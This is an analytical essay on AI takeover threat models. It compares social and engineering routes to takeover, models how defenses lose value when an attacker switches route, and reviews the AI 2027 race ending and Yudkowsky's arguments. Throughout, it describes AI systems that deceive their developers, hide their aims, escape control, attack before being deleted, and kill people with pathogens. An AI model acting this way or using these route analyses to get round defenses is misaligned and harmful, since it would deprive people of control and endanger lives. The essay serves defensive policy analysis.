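# Which defenses against AI takeover would matter if an AI could bypass politics through technology?

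## Two routes to takeover and the defenses on each

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. Researchers who take the possibility seriously disagree about how it would happen. Some picture an AI that gains power through human institutions by persuading officials, making money, hiring staff and collecting authority until nobody can overrule it. Others picture an AI that needs few people because it can break into computer systems, build machines or make weapons.

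The disagreement matters for policy. Courts, a free press and rules requiring human sign-off obstruct an AI that needs human cooperation, while air filters and guarded power stations obstruct one that no longer needs it. A government that concentrates its money and attention on one group of defenses may be little safer if the attack takes the other route.

### What counts as a takeover

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) uses "takeover" only for cases in which AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. This excludes cases in which people use AI to seize power for themselves, or in which AI makes the world too complicated for anyone to steer. Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. Under domination, AI systems illegitimately make people do things they would not otherwise do. Under incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build decent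 lives, with food, shelter and social ties. Under disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. The definition above is based on disenfranchisement, so an event could count as a takeover even if it left people healthy, rich and well entertained.

The usual argument that an AI might attempt a takeover is that some systems will pursue goals, and that money, technology and influence help with almost any goal. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, and he finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems, which he calls a speculative prospect. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has dismissed the existential threat as "preposterously ridiculous", but his two co-winners, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, take it seriously. Comparing defenses requires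 assuming that an AI makes the attempt and then looking for what would stop it.

### Social, engineering and mixed routes

A route is a chain of steps that takes an AI from its starting position to lasting control. A step is decisive if the attempt fails without it. On the social route, the decisive steps are things people do because an AI persuades, pays, deceives or orders them. On the engineering route, the decisive steps are technical and need little or no human consent. A mixed route needs both kinds of decisive step, for example political trust first and weapons later. Most imaginable attacks fall between the purely social and purely engineering routes, as four cases show.

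An AI could win an election for a candidate it controls by sending each voter tailored falsehoods. This plan is close to the social end because, although software writes the messages, the plan works only if enough people vote as the AI wishes and officials, soldiers and tax collectors then obey the winner. If the AI instead hacked the machines that count the votes, it would no longer need the voters' cooperation, but it would still need officials to obey the winner.

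Hiring people through false companies is also social because their work is a decisive step, even though they agree only to ordinary jobs such as delivery or welding, not to a takeover. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a small real case in which an AI deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, into solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Solving one puzzle is far from giving an AI world power, but the case shows that a person can help an AI without knowing what they are helping. If the people hired are building robots or fitting out a laboratory, the route is mixed.

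Hacking a power grid is much closer to engineering than to politics, because the attacker does not need the operators' agreement. Still, intrusions often start with an employee opening a malicious message. A blackout alone also does not give the attacker lasting control, because repair crews restore the power. The attacker needs a next step, which could be extortion or more hacking.

The release of a pathogen is the clearest engineering case, because once released, it spreads without anyone's vote, payment or order. But until AI systems have robots that can do laboratory work, they need people to sell and handle the supplies before the release. So this route also depends on people at the start, though less so as laboratories automate.

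The forum post *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) describes two threats at different points on this scale. In the slow, mixed route, an AI works its way into the economy and perhaps into government and the armed forces, hides its aims, gains control of factories, and strikes when it is strong enough. The other threat is an early "blitz" by an AI that is superhuman in some fields, such as hacking, but lacks broad superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work). It attacks during development or soon after, with mass cyberattacks on power, finance and communications, and it may pay or blackmail people to build robots. Such an attack would probably fail, but an AI that expects its developers to delete it might still prefer a small chance of success to none.

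The split between social and technical means goes back at least to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives his six "superpowers" for an AI that wants control of the world:

- intelligence amplification, for improving its own intelligence
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, for escaping control and winning support
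- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and also for escaping control
- technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the rest

Social manipulation belongs to the social route, and hacking and technology research belong to the engineering route. Money helps with both. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. He also expects an AI to be able to use some skills to gain others. An AI that is good at AI research, for example, could build the social skills it lacks, so its early weaknesses are a poor guide to the route it will take later. In his scenario, the AI first acts covertly, pretending to be nice, and then overtly, when it may start by killing people to remove opposition. Later writers have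 weighted these abilities differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenarios, for example, rely almost entirely on technology.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom moves too quickly from intelligence to power. Davis pointed out that much larger increases in brain size came before humans appeared and brought no comparable gain in power. If he is right, a very intelligent AI could keep depending on human labor and permission for a long time, and the social route would matter more.

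### What each defense does

Societal defenses work through people and institutions. The oldest are institutional checks, which divide authority. A president commands the army, but a legislature pays for it and a court can rule an order unlawful. A company's board can dismiss its chief executive. The law makes one body's act void or punishable without another's consent, so anyone who wants control has to win over several bodies. But, as Otto and SammyDMartin note, police can act only once somebody has broken a law, so they could not act against an AI that gained power by lawful persuasion.

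Epistemic security is a society's ability to form true beliefs and make sound decisions while others try to mislead it. The tools include methods for authenticating recordings and documents, records of where they came from, software that detects manipulation campaigns, and trustworthy advice for the officials whose judgment matters most. These tools don't forbid anything, and they help only if people use them before making decisions.

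Identity checks require a business to verify who is behind an account, payment or order before serving the customer. Banks already have to do this, and a government can extend the duty to firms that rent out computing power or sell sensitive laboratory supplies. Sellers risk a penalty if they serve a customer without a real name. Identity checks are the most direct defense against the false companies.

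A decision chokepoint is a point where an action cannot go ahead until a human approves it. It can be just a rule, such as a form that needs a signature, or a piece of hardware, such as a pair of locks that two people must open together. An AI with access to the right database can forge an electronic approval, but it needs a robot or a helper in the room to turn a metal key.

Physical defenses include biosecurity measures such as filters and ultraviolet lamps that clean indoor air, protective equipment that keeps germs away from the wearer, and detection systems that aim to find new pathogens early enough for a response. A filter works regardless of who released a germ or why. Otto and SammyDMartin also count faster vaccine design and the screening of synthetic DNA orders as biological defenses, though screening works through a supplier and so is much like an identity check. Outside biology,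 physical protection includes hardened power grids and data centers, spare equipment, guards, sensors, and defenses against drones.

Limits on compute, the chips and data centers used to train and run AI systems, would hinder an AI on either route to takeover, because it could run only fewer or slower copies of itself. A government can restrict the sale of chips, license large data centers or cut their power. These limits depend on inspectors and officials willing to enforce them, so an AI with enough political influence could have them lifted.

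Cybersecurity belongs to both groups. Finding flaws, patching software and spotting intruders helps protect the valves and switches of a power station, as well as the bank records, voter rolls and approval systems that societal defenses depend on. For example, an identity check fails if an intruder can add a fake person to the register. Cybersecurity also protects the data centers where an AI runs, which can help prevent the AI from escaping.

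### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known story of a mixed route. It is a month-by-month scenario with two endings, "slowdown" and "race".

In the race ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the field, with a Chinese rival two months behind. In October 2027 its safety researchers have evidence that its best system, Agent-4, is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the system. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins the committee's trust with the evidence it provides, and becomes an adviser to legislators, cabinet officials and military leaders. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the generals agree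 to take humans out of the loop. Both countries open special economic zones where AI plans production and governments waive bureaucratic rules. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose a peace deal under which one new system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. The deal is a sham because Consensus-1 serves the aims of the AIs that designed it. It waits while poverty ends and most diseases become curable. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

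*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and it is presented as one possible future among many. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the team's single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, with medians somewhat later. The scenario does not claim that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, and its plot is meant to hold together even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. Its assumption of a single front-runner is weaker. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from AI Futures Project, starts from the observation that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and it gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. Competitors might expose a treacherous AI, but they might also build one of their own. In the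 race ending of *AI 2027*, the Chinese AI is the one that understands what Agent-5 is doing, and the two strike a bargain.

A decision chokepoint was already in place in this takeover. In October 2027, a committee with the power to stop Agent-4 heard the warning and voted to continue. One changed vote would have produced a tie. The evidence against Agent-4 was only circumstantial, and the committee's members feared losing to China. Better tests for hidden aims, run by people who did not depend on Agent-4, would have helped more than requiring another approval. Identity checks would not have helped the committee or the officials who later took Agent-5's advice, since those officials trusted Agent-5 knowing that it was an AI.

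In the AI 2027 scenario, the time to use institutional checks and compute limits was the last two months of 2027. Congress had already issued subpoenas, and most of the public favored talks with China, but the President sided with OpenBrain. The company was running 400,000 copies of Agent-5, which humans could still have shut down. According to AI 2027, December was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. By mid-2028 Agent-5 had complete control of the company's compute. Cybersecurity had failed earlier, because OpenBrain had put Agent-4 in charge of guarding its network.

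A law requiring human approval for each use of force would have been an obstacle to takeover in 2028, unless the officials who trusted Agent-5 repealed it. In 2029, international monitors watched America replace Agent-5 on its chips. They could confirm that the new system was installed, but they could not tell from that what its goals were.

Biological and anti-drone defenses would not be tested until the attack in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks they could prevent such a clean victory for the AIs. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, grants that a friendly rival AI could foil any one plan of attack but expects power to be too concentrated by then. Under the definition of takeover used here, though, humanity has lost before the first death. By late 2029 its leaders only pretend to lead, and everyone knows that the AIs could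 overpower them. Clean air and protective suits might save many lives in 2030, but on their own they would not give people back the power to decide.

This order of events depends on Agent-5 being willing to wait. In the scenario, it could plausibly have attempted an open coup in December 2027 but held back because humans might have switched it off. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon, as Otto and SammyDMartin describe, would have no reason to spend two years on politics. It would attack power stations and communications networks first, perhaps before any committee had met.

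## How to value a defense when the attacker can choose its route

The value of a defense is how much it lowers an AI's chance of taking over. This reduction is easy to overestimate, because an AI that meets an obstacle on one route can switch to another. Economists who study terrorism call this substitution. It can cancel most of a defense's apparent benefit, unless the defense protects a shared step, one that both the social and the engineering route require.

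### Layers on a single route

Defenses on a single route work in series, so an attack has to get past each of them in turn. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide them into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from growing to a global scale. Resilience, which more generally means the ability to absorb harm and recover, here keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making recovery impossible. They write the chance that a given threat causes extinction as

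p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the threat gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience.

Halving any one of these factors halves p. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore compare layers by how many times a budget could halve each factor, rather than by how many percentage points it would remove. In their example, once a large asteroid has struck, little can stop the damage from becoming global. This means g is close to 1 and hard to reduce, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. When all three layers have a decent chance of working, a large budget is best spread across them, because the cheap improvements to any one layer run out.

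Prevention depends heavily on people's tendency to avoid and discourage whatever harms them. The simplest way for a harmful process to get past prevention is to need "minimal assistance from people", which also defines the engineering route. A hostile AI could also undermine resilience by anticipating survivors' plans and looking for their shelters, and survival alone would not undo a takeover.

The formula covers one threat at a time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out interactions between layers and between risks, and an attacker's choice of route is one such interaction.

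### Two routes with a shared step

A small model can include the attacker's choice of route. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that an AI can try a social route or an engineering route, and that both need outside help or supplies, such as money, rented computing power or laboratory materials. The AI gets these with probability 0.8. If it does, the rest of the social route works with probability 0.75, and the rest of the engineering route with probability 0.5. The social route therefore succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the engineering route with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. An AI that knows these figures and makes one attempt picks the social route, so the risk of takeover is 0.6.

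A government can focus on defending the step used only by the social route, the step used only by the engineering route, or the step both routes share.

| Defense | Social route | Engineering route | Risk if the AI picks the better route | Risk if it tries both independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Halve the social-only step | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| Halve the engineering-only step | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
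| Halve the shared step | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.44 |

Halving the AI's chance of succeeding at the social-only step cuts the social route's chance of success by 0.3, but the risk falls by only 0.2 because the AI switches to engineering. All of that reduction comes from lowering the step's chance from 0.75 to 0.5, at which point both routes have a 0.4 chance of success. Making the step harder still, or even impossible, doesn't reduce the risk further because the AI can still take the engineering route.

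Halving only the AI's chance of success at the engineering-only step does not lower the risk, because the AI was not going to use that route. But if the government has already halved the AI's chance at the social-only step, the same measure lowers the risk from 0.4 to 0.3. Testing each defense separately would miss this benefit.

Halving the chance of passing the shared step makes both routes less likely to succeed, and the risk falls to 0.3. If s is the chance of passing the shared step, and a and b are the chances of completing the rest of the social and engineering routes, the risk is s times the larger of a and b. Halving s therefore always halves the risk, while lowering a helps only until a falls to b. This formula doesn't account for how hard each defense is to put in place, though. Making supplies half as easy to get may require sellers in every country to cooperate, while one legislature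 might be able to reform its own elections.

An AI that can run many copies of itself may be able to try both routes at once. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.76. Halving the AI's chance of passing the social-only step lowers this to 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.58, and further social hardening keeps helping until only the engineering route's 0.4 is left. Full independence is a strong assumption, because it means the AI could fail to get supplies for one route and still get them for the other. If a single success or failure at the shared step decides both, the risk starts at 0.7. It falls to 0.55 if the government halves the AI's chance at the social-only step, and to 0.35 if it halves the chance at the shared step. The attempts might also interfere with each other, since a failed bid for political power would alert the people guarding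 laboratories and power stations.

The model treats all takeovers as equally bad. But the social route might leave people alive, while the engineering route might start with a pathogen. If so, halving the success chance of the social-only step replaces a 0.6 chance of a peaceful takeover with a 0.4 chance of one that kills much of the population, and even a failed attempt could kill millions. This concern matters less if the social route also ends in mass killing, as it does in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

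### A technical route that needs no human help

Defending the shared step protects people only while the AI needs human help. A very capable AI might have a technical route that needs none, for example if it already controls robots that can run laboratories and factories. Let q be the chance that the AI has such a route, and suppose the route succeeds with probability 0.9. An AI that has this route will use it, whatever happens at the shared step.

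The risk is then (1 − q) × 0.6 + q × 0.9. Halving the shared step reduces only the first term, to (1 − q) × 0.3, so the expected gain is also (1 − q) × 0.3. That is 0.27 if q is 0.1, 0.15 if q is 0.5, and 0.03 if q is 0.9. The gain from halving the social-only step shrinks in the same way, from 0.2 to (1 − q) × 0.2.

Physical defenses become more valuable as q rises. Suppose that clean air, protective equipment and guarded infrastructure halve the independent technical route's chance of success, from 0.9 to 0.45. An AI that has this route would then do better to switch to the social route, which has a 0.6 chance, so the expected gain from the defenses is q × 0.3. With these numbers, physical defenses reduce the risk more than defending the shared step does only if q is above one half. Each defense also makes the other more valuable. If the government has already halved the shared step, the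 AI can no longer switch to a route with a 0.6 chance, and the expected gain from physical defenses rises to q × 0.45.

People who disagree about the routes are often disagreeing about q. The value of q depends on how capable the AI is and should rise as laboratories and factories automate, so a defense that is a good investment now may be a poor one later.

### What happened when airports installed metal detectors

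Terrorism is a real case of substitution. In 1973 the United States began requiring searches of all airline passengers and their hand luggage before boarding. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976*, Landes (1977) used the pattern of earlier hijackings to estimate that, without mandatory screening and with the chance of catching a hijacker unchanged from 1972, there would have been between 41 and 67 hijackings from 1973 to 1976 in addition to the 11 that took place. He called the program highly effective but put its cost at between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking it deterred.

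Landes counted only hijackings, so his estimate could not show whether terrorists had switched to other kinds of attack. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined several kinds together, using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. It used vector autoregression, which relates the number of attacks of each kind to earlier numbers of every kind, and tested for shifts after each of six policies. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but they increased kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages. Fortified embassies suffered fewer barricade missions in the long run, but assassinations rose.

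*The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) combined the results of five studies of airport security. It found about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention programs. The overall change was not statistically significant. These results are consistent with attackers switching almost entirely from hijackings to other attacks, but the evidence is thin. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, and among more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, the review found only seven that evaluated a counterterrorism program with even moderate rigor.

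Counting incidents also hides how much harm each one does. *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (Enders and Sandler, 2001) points out that the embassy attacks that declined had usually injured nobody, while the assassinations that replaced them killed staff who had left the secure grounds. A government could therefore have recorded fewer attacks even as deaths rose.

In *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion Following the Introduction of Airport Metal Detectors*, Hsu and Apel (2015) argue that substitution is far from inevitable. Criminologists often find the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", in which a measure against one crime also reduces others. Hsu and Apel studied groups that had attacked aviation before airports introduced metal detectors, and found a mixture of substitution and diffusion across methods, targets and weapons. So it matters whether an attacker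 has a good alternative, and in the route model the attacker always does.

The usual remedy is similar to defending a step that the routes share. Enders and Sandler advise authorities to make every kind of attack harder, for example by limiting terrorists' resources or gathering intelligence on their operations. But attackers can also find substitutes for a shared resource. According to Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019), in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, limits on terrorist financing strained al-Qaida and its affiliates after 2001. Fairly soon, terrorist groups found new income, such as ransoms, and other ways to move money, such as the informal hawala system. An AI refused by one supplier could likewise try another, steal what it needs or learn to do without it. A defense halves the AI's chance of completing the shared step only if it covers most of these alternatives.

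Terrorist groups are an imperfect guide to AI. They attack repeatedly, and in Enders and Sandler's theory they divide their resources among methods until an extra dollar brings the same expected gain from each. An AI might get one attempt and put everything into it. It could switch routes more easily than a terrorist group if its copies already have the skills for both, but switching would be hard if the new plan took years of secret preparation.

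A defense can also make another route easier, which the route model leaves out. An essay in The Course Correct, a series on misconceptions about attack and defense, imagines a country that walls itself off from two neighbors. One of them has biological weapons but has never used them because it fears the disease would spread back across the border, and the wall removes that fear. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, Agent-4 guards OpenBrain's network. However well this keeps human hackers out, it also helps Agent-4 escape control.

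### Layers that fail together

Defense in depth means using several imperfect layers of protection, so that an attack must get through all of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the value of this approach depends on whether the layers fail independently. If ten layers each have a 10% chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that they all fail is one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, that chance is still 10%, and the other nine layers add nothing to the first.

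Defenses on the shared step of the route model can also fail together. Suppose that an identity check and a separate screening of orders each halve the AI's chance of getting supplies. If they work independently, the risk falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and then to 0.15. Now suppose that both rely on the same register of customers, and that the AI has a 0.2 chance of defeating both by tampering with it. The risk is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.24. Adding more checks that use the register can never bring the risk below 0.12. A third such check that halves the AI's chance would lower the risk to 0.18, while an independent check that stops only 30 percent of attempts would lower it to about 0.17. Dung and Mai similarly think that research should often favor a less reliable technique if it fails under different conditions from the rest.

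They examined seven alignment techniques, which are meant to make an AI system itself safe, against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the techniques are relatively cheap to add to current systems: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong system under a weaker supervisor. These three share almost all their weaknesses because they rely on the same standard way of building AI. One weakness is deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to share its developers' goals until they can no longer stop it.

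Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which are less similar techniques. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose deception but would fail if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering reads and changes the patterns inside a system that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Collusion doesn't threaten it, but a system that learned to deceive early in training might fool it. Together the two cover nearly all seven conditions. The exception is a system that behaves well in training but learns lessons from it that are dangerous in new situations. Six of the seven techniques share this weakness. The analysis is exploratory and theoretical, so it includes no measured correlations.

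Defenses outside the AI can share weaknesses too. In *AI 2027*, the committee, cabinet officials and generals are seemingly separate checks, which all fail at once because of trust in Agent-5.

### Defenses that buy time and defenses that deter

Some defenses only slow an attack down. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors note that slowing the spread of a threat helps if something else can eventually stop or reverse the damage. Suppose a defense delays the AI in the route model by a year without changing its chance of success. If nothing else happens in that year, the risk is still 0.6. If the extra year gives people a 0.25 chance of discovering the plot and shutting the AI down in time, the risk falls to 0.45.

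The AI can also use the year. If its chance of succeeding at the engineering-only step rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the engineering route's overall chance of success rises to 0.72. The delay then reduces the risk only if people have a better than one in six chance of stopping the AI during that year. Delay is therefore most useful when defenders have something specific to finish, such as a vaccine or a test for hidden goals.

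A defense can also work by making an attempt look unattractive. In Enders and Sandler's theory, a terrorist group divides its resources between legal activities and attacks so as to maximize

E(U) = π × U(W_S) + (1 − π) × U(W_F)

Here π is the chance that an attack succeeds, W_S and W_F are the group's wealth, including political gains, after success and failure, and U is the value the group puts on each. A simpler version is enough for a single takeover attempt. If success is worth 1 to the AI, failure 0, and making no attempt v, the AI attempts a takeover only if its chance of success is greater than v.

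If v is 0.35, halving the AI's chance of passing the social-only step still leaves it a route with a 0.4 chance of success, so it tries. Halving its chance of passing the shared step lowers its best chance of success to 0.3, so it does not try, and the risk falls to zero. Vitalik Buterin's claim that partial defenses can deter an AI relies on this effect. But v is close to zero for an AI that expects deletion, so partial defenses would not deter it.

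The hijacking studies offer some evidence that deterrence works. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) found that new attempts were less likely when metal detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more certain. The Course Correct essay is skeptical that defensive technologies will deter much. Governments can also try to raise v. *The Trade Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) lists lowering the cost of nonviolent action as one option against terrorism. For an AI, the equivalent might be a credible promise that its developers will not delete it if it cooperates.

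Deterrence works only if the attacker knows about the defense, but that knowledge also helps it choose a route. Suppose the government secretly halves the AI's chance of succeeding at the social-only step. The AI still takes the social route, expecting a 0.6 chance of success, but its actual chance is 0.3. If the government had announced the defense, the AI would have switched to engineering and had a 0.4 chance. Secrecy is therefore better unless knowing about the defense could deter the AI from attacking at all. Many societal defenses can't be kept secret, because laws and court powers are public.

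## The case that a superintelligence would go around society

The most pessimistic writers on AI takeover reject the route model's assumption that defenders can list an attacker's routes. They expect a superintelligence to use means nobody has thought of, and conclude that preparing for the known routes would achieve very little.

The best known of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008) already warned that people tend to think they understand AI before they do. His fullest statement is MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons, first posted in 2022, for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. Most of the list concerns the difficulty of giving an AI safe goals, but it also contains the parts of an argument about defenses:

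1. A superintelligence can find technical means of taking over that humans cannot foresee.
2. Some of these means need few human accomplices.
3. The AI will not act openly until it expects to win.
4. So defenses built against known routes buy little safety.

### From unforeseeable means to useless defenses

Machines can go beyond what humans know. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. A powerful AI also considers options that people never look at, so people cannot check its plans by going through the options themselves. He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the design of an air conditioner. That person could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on laws of nature they don't know.

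Yudkowsky applies the same comparison to human minds, which people also understand poorly. A superintelligence might therefore win over the staff guarding it by methods that nobody could explain even after seeing them work. So the argument applies even to an AI that works through people, because it requires only that people cannot anticipate what the AI will do to them or to the physical world.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' summary (2025), the book argues that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. An online supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, explains why they expect such an AI to have far better technology than humans. Technology can do at least what living things already do. Algae, for example, are microscopic solar-powered factories that can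 double their numbers in less than a day. Evolution produced them by accumulating useful copying errors one at a time, so it rarely reached designs that need several changes at once. It also built them largely from proteins, which hold their shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in iron or diamond. A designer that plans ahead could choose stronger materials and make many changes together.

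MIRI's essay describes a route to takeover that needs few accomplices. An AI gets onto the internet, orders biological materials from commercial laboratories, and bribes or persuades one person to do the lab work without knowing that an AI is involved. The product is a tiny factory that builds more machines, which spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. After the first stage, the AI would no longer depend on human infrastructure. Yudkowsky offers this scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

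An AI with such a plan would have good reason to hide it. Yudkowsky expects it to convince its programmers that it is friendly and to conceal its real aims until it is nearly certain to win once it acts openly. Defenders would then never see a failed attempt. He thinks nearly all of the danger comes from this lack of second chances, because people usually solve hard technical problems by failing and trying again.

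Yudkowsky expects several superintelligences with different goals to strike a bargain that leaves humanity out, so friendly AIs might not protect people even if they could anticipate what humans can't. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is also pessimistic about using good AIs as guards, because attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act, and the good AIs may lack resources. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

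### Why this camp puts prevention first

An AI that can find an unforeseen way around a parliament can presumably find one around an air filter. The argument from unforeseeable means is therefore a reason to rely less on biosecurity and guarded power stations, as well as on courts and identity checks. The case for moving money from institutions to biosecurity rests on a weaker claim, that only societal defenses fail, though people sometimes use the broader argument to support it. The weaker claim applies to an AI that can get past people but still has to attack with something familiar, such as a germ, a drone or a computer virus.

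Suppose that in the route model q, the chance that the AI has a technical route needing no human help, is 0.9. With the earlier figures for each route's success, the risk of takeover is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87. If the technical route is a germ, and clean air and protective equipment halve its chance of success, the AI has a better chance with the social route, and the risk falls to 0.6. If the technical route is one nobody prepared for, the equipment has no effect and the risk stays at 0.87. Reducing the chance that anyone builds the AI by a third would lower the risk from 0.87 to 0.58, whatever the route.

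The story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book involves a pathogen, according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* But *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that the book presents the story as only one example, since nobody can know the real path. Better air filters might stop that plot, but on the book's view they would not prevent the takeover, because an AI that expected the filters would choose another plan. This is an extreme form of the substitution that Enders and Sandler found among terrorists.

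If no later defense can be relied on, the remaining option is to prevent anyone from building the AI. In 2022 Yudkowsky doubted that restraint would be enough. He expected five others to gain the power to destroy the world within two years of the leader, because suitable chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. Even if every major developer held back, he thought this would only delay the danger unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. He therefore thought the first developers would have to stop everyone else by using a powerful AI that they could trust. He called this a "pivotal" use, and his deliberately exaggerated example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems. He scorned milder projects, such as having a language model improve public debate on Twitter, because they would not stop the next developer.

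Byrnes considers three extreme options: forcibly preventing all AGIs, letting friendly AIs that do not accept human correction defend the world, and building a massive defense system after a first catastrophe. He thinks none of them is likely to happen. *The Problem*, a later MIRI essay, calls on governments to halt development, and treaties limiting compute are one way to do that.

But a halt ordered by governments depends on legislatures, inspectors and a public that believes the warnings. Strong institutions and epistemic security could therefore be valuable before anyone builds a superintelligence, even if they would be useless afterwards. Yudkowsky's dismissal of public debate makes sense if only a pivotal use of AI can prevent disaster, but much less sense if the plan is to persuade governments to halt development.

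### Would it always think of something better?

A person who believes that a superintelligence will always find a way to reach its goal has no reason to study any particular defense. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the blog Nintil, traces this belief to what Yudkowsky calls Vingean uncertainty. A Go player facing a program far stronger than any human can be confident of losing without being able to predict a single move. In the same way, people might be confident that a superintelligence will reach its goal without knowing how.

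The comparison with Go is weaker than it looks, because the two sides in Go start in roughly equal positions, and even a perfect player can lose from a bad enough position. A takeover likewise depends on what the AI can reach as well as how well it plans. Nintil's essay gives the example of a small data center in the middle of the Amazon jungle, where even a very capable AI could do nothing of interest.

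The essay also objects to the air conditioner example because it relies on people in the past not knowing the relevant physics, whereas people today roughly know the laws that govern ordinary matter. An AI's detailed plans might be alien, but its main steps would probably be familiar. It would need resources and protection from being switched off. At first it would send requests over the internet, and would probably hack, bribe and impersonate people. Later it would have to give people orders or build robots.

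This reply is more convincing about machines than about people. Knowing the laws of physics doesn't tell anyone which arguments will persuade an official, and the essay offers little support for its claim that no large regularities in human behavior remain to be found. It also concedes that software can surprise even the engineers who wrote it. But foreseeing the main steps of an attack is often enough to defend against it. An air filter can work without anyone knowing which germ is coming, and a limit on computing power applies whatever the AI intends to compute. An unexpected detail is not enough to defeat such a defense, because the AI's plan has to avoid the whole category of attack that the defense covers.

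A related dispute is whether debunking one example should make the general claim less believable. In the LessWrong discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a review of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example, one commenter imagined a woman who keeps predicting that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are fine, she says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The commenter argued that she might be right, but her listeners should trust her prediction a little less. Another commenter replied that the real prediction was sabotage, and that exploding boilers were only one way a saboteur might sink the ship. The first side answered that anyone would become more doubtful if ten examples chosen as the clearest all failed, so a single failure should make them at least slightly more doubtful.

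How much a failed example should count against the claim depends on how often a good example would turn up if the claim were true. Suppose someone gives a 0.8 chance that a superintelligence could take over by purely technical means, and thinks an outsider's favorite example would survive expert scrutiny 50% of the time if that is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If the example fails, the probability should fall to (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 0.69. If the survival rates were instead 5% and 1%, it should fall only to about 0.79.

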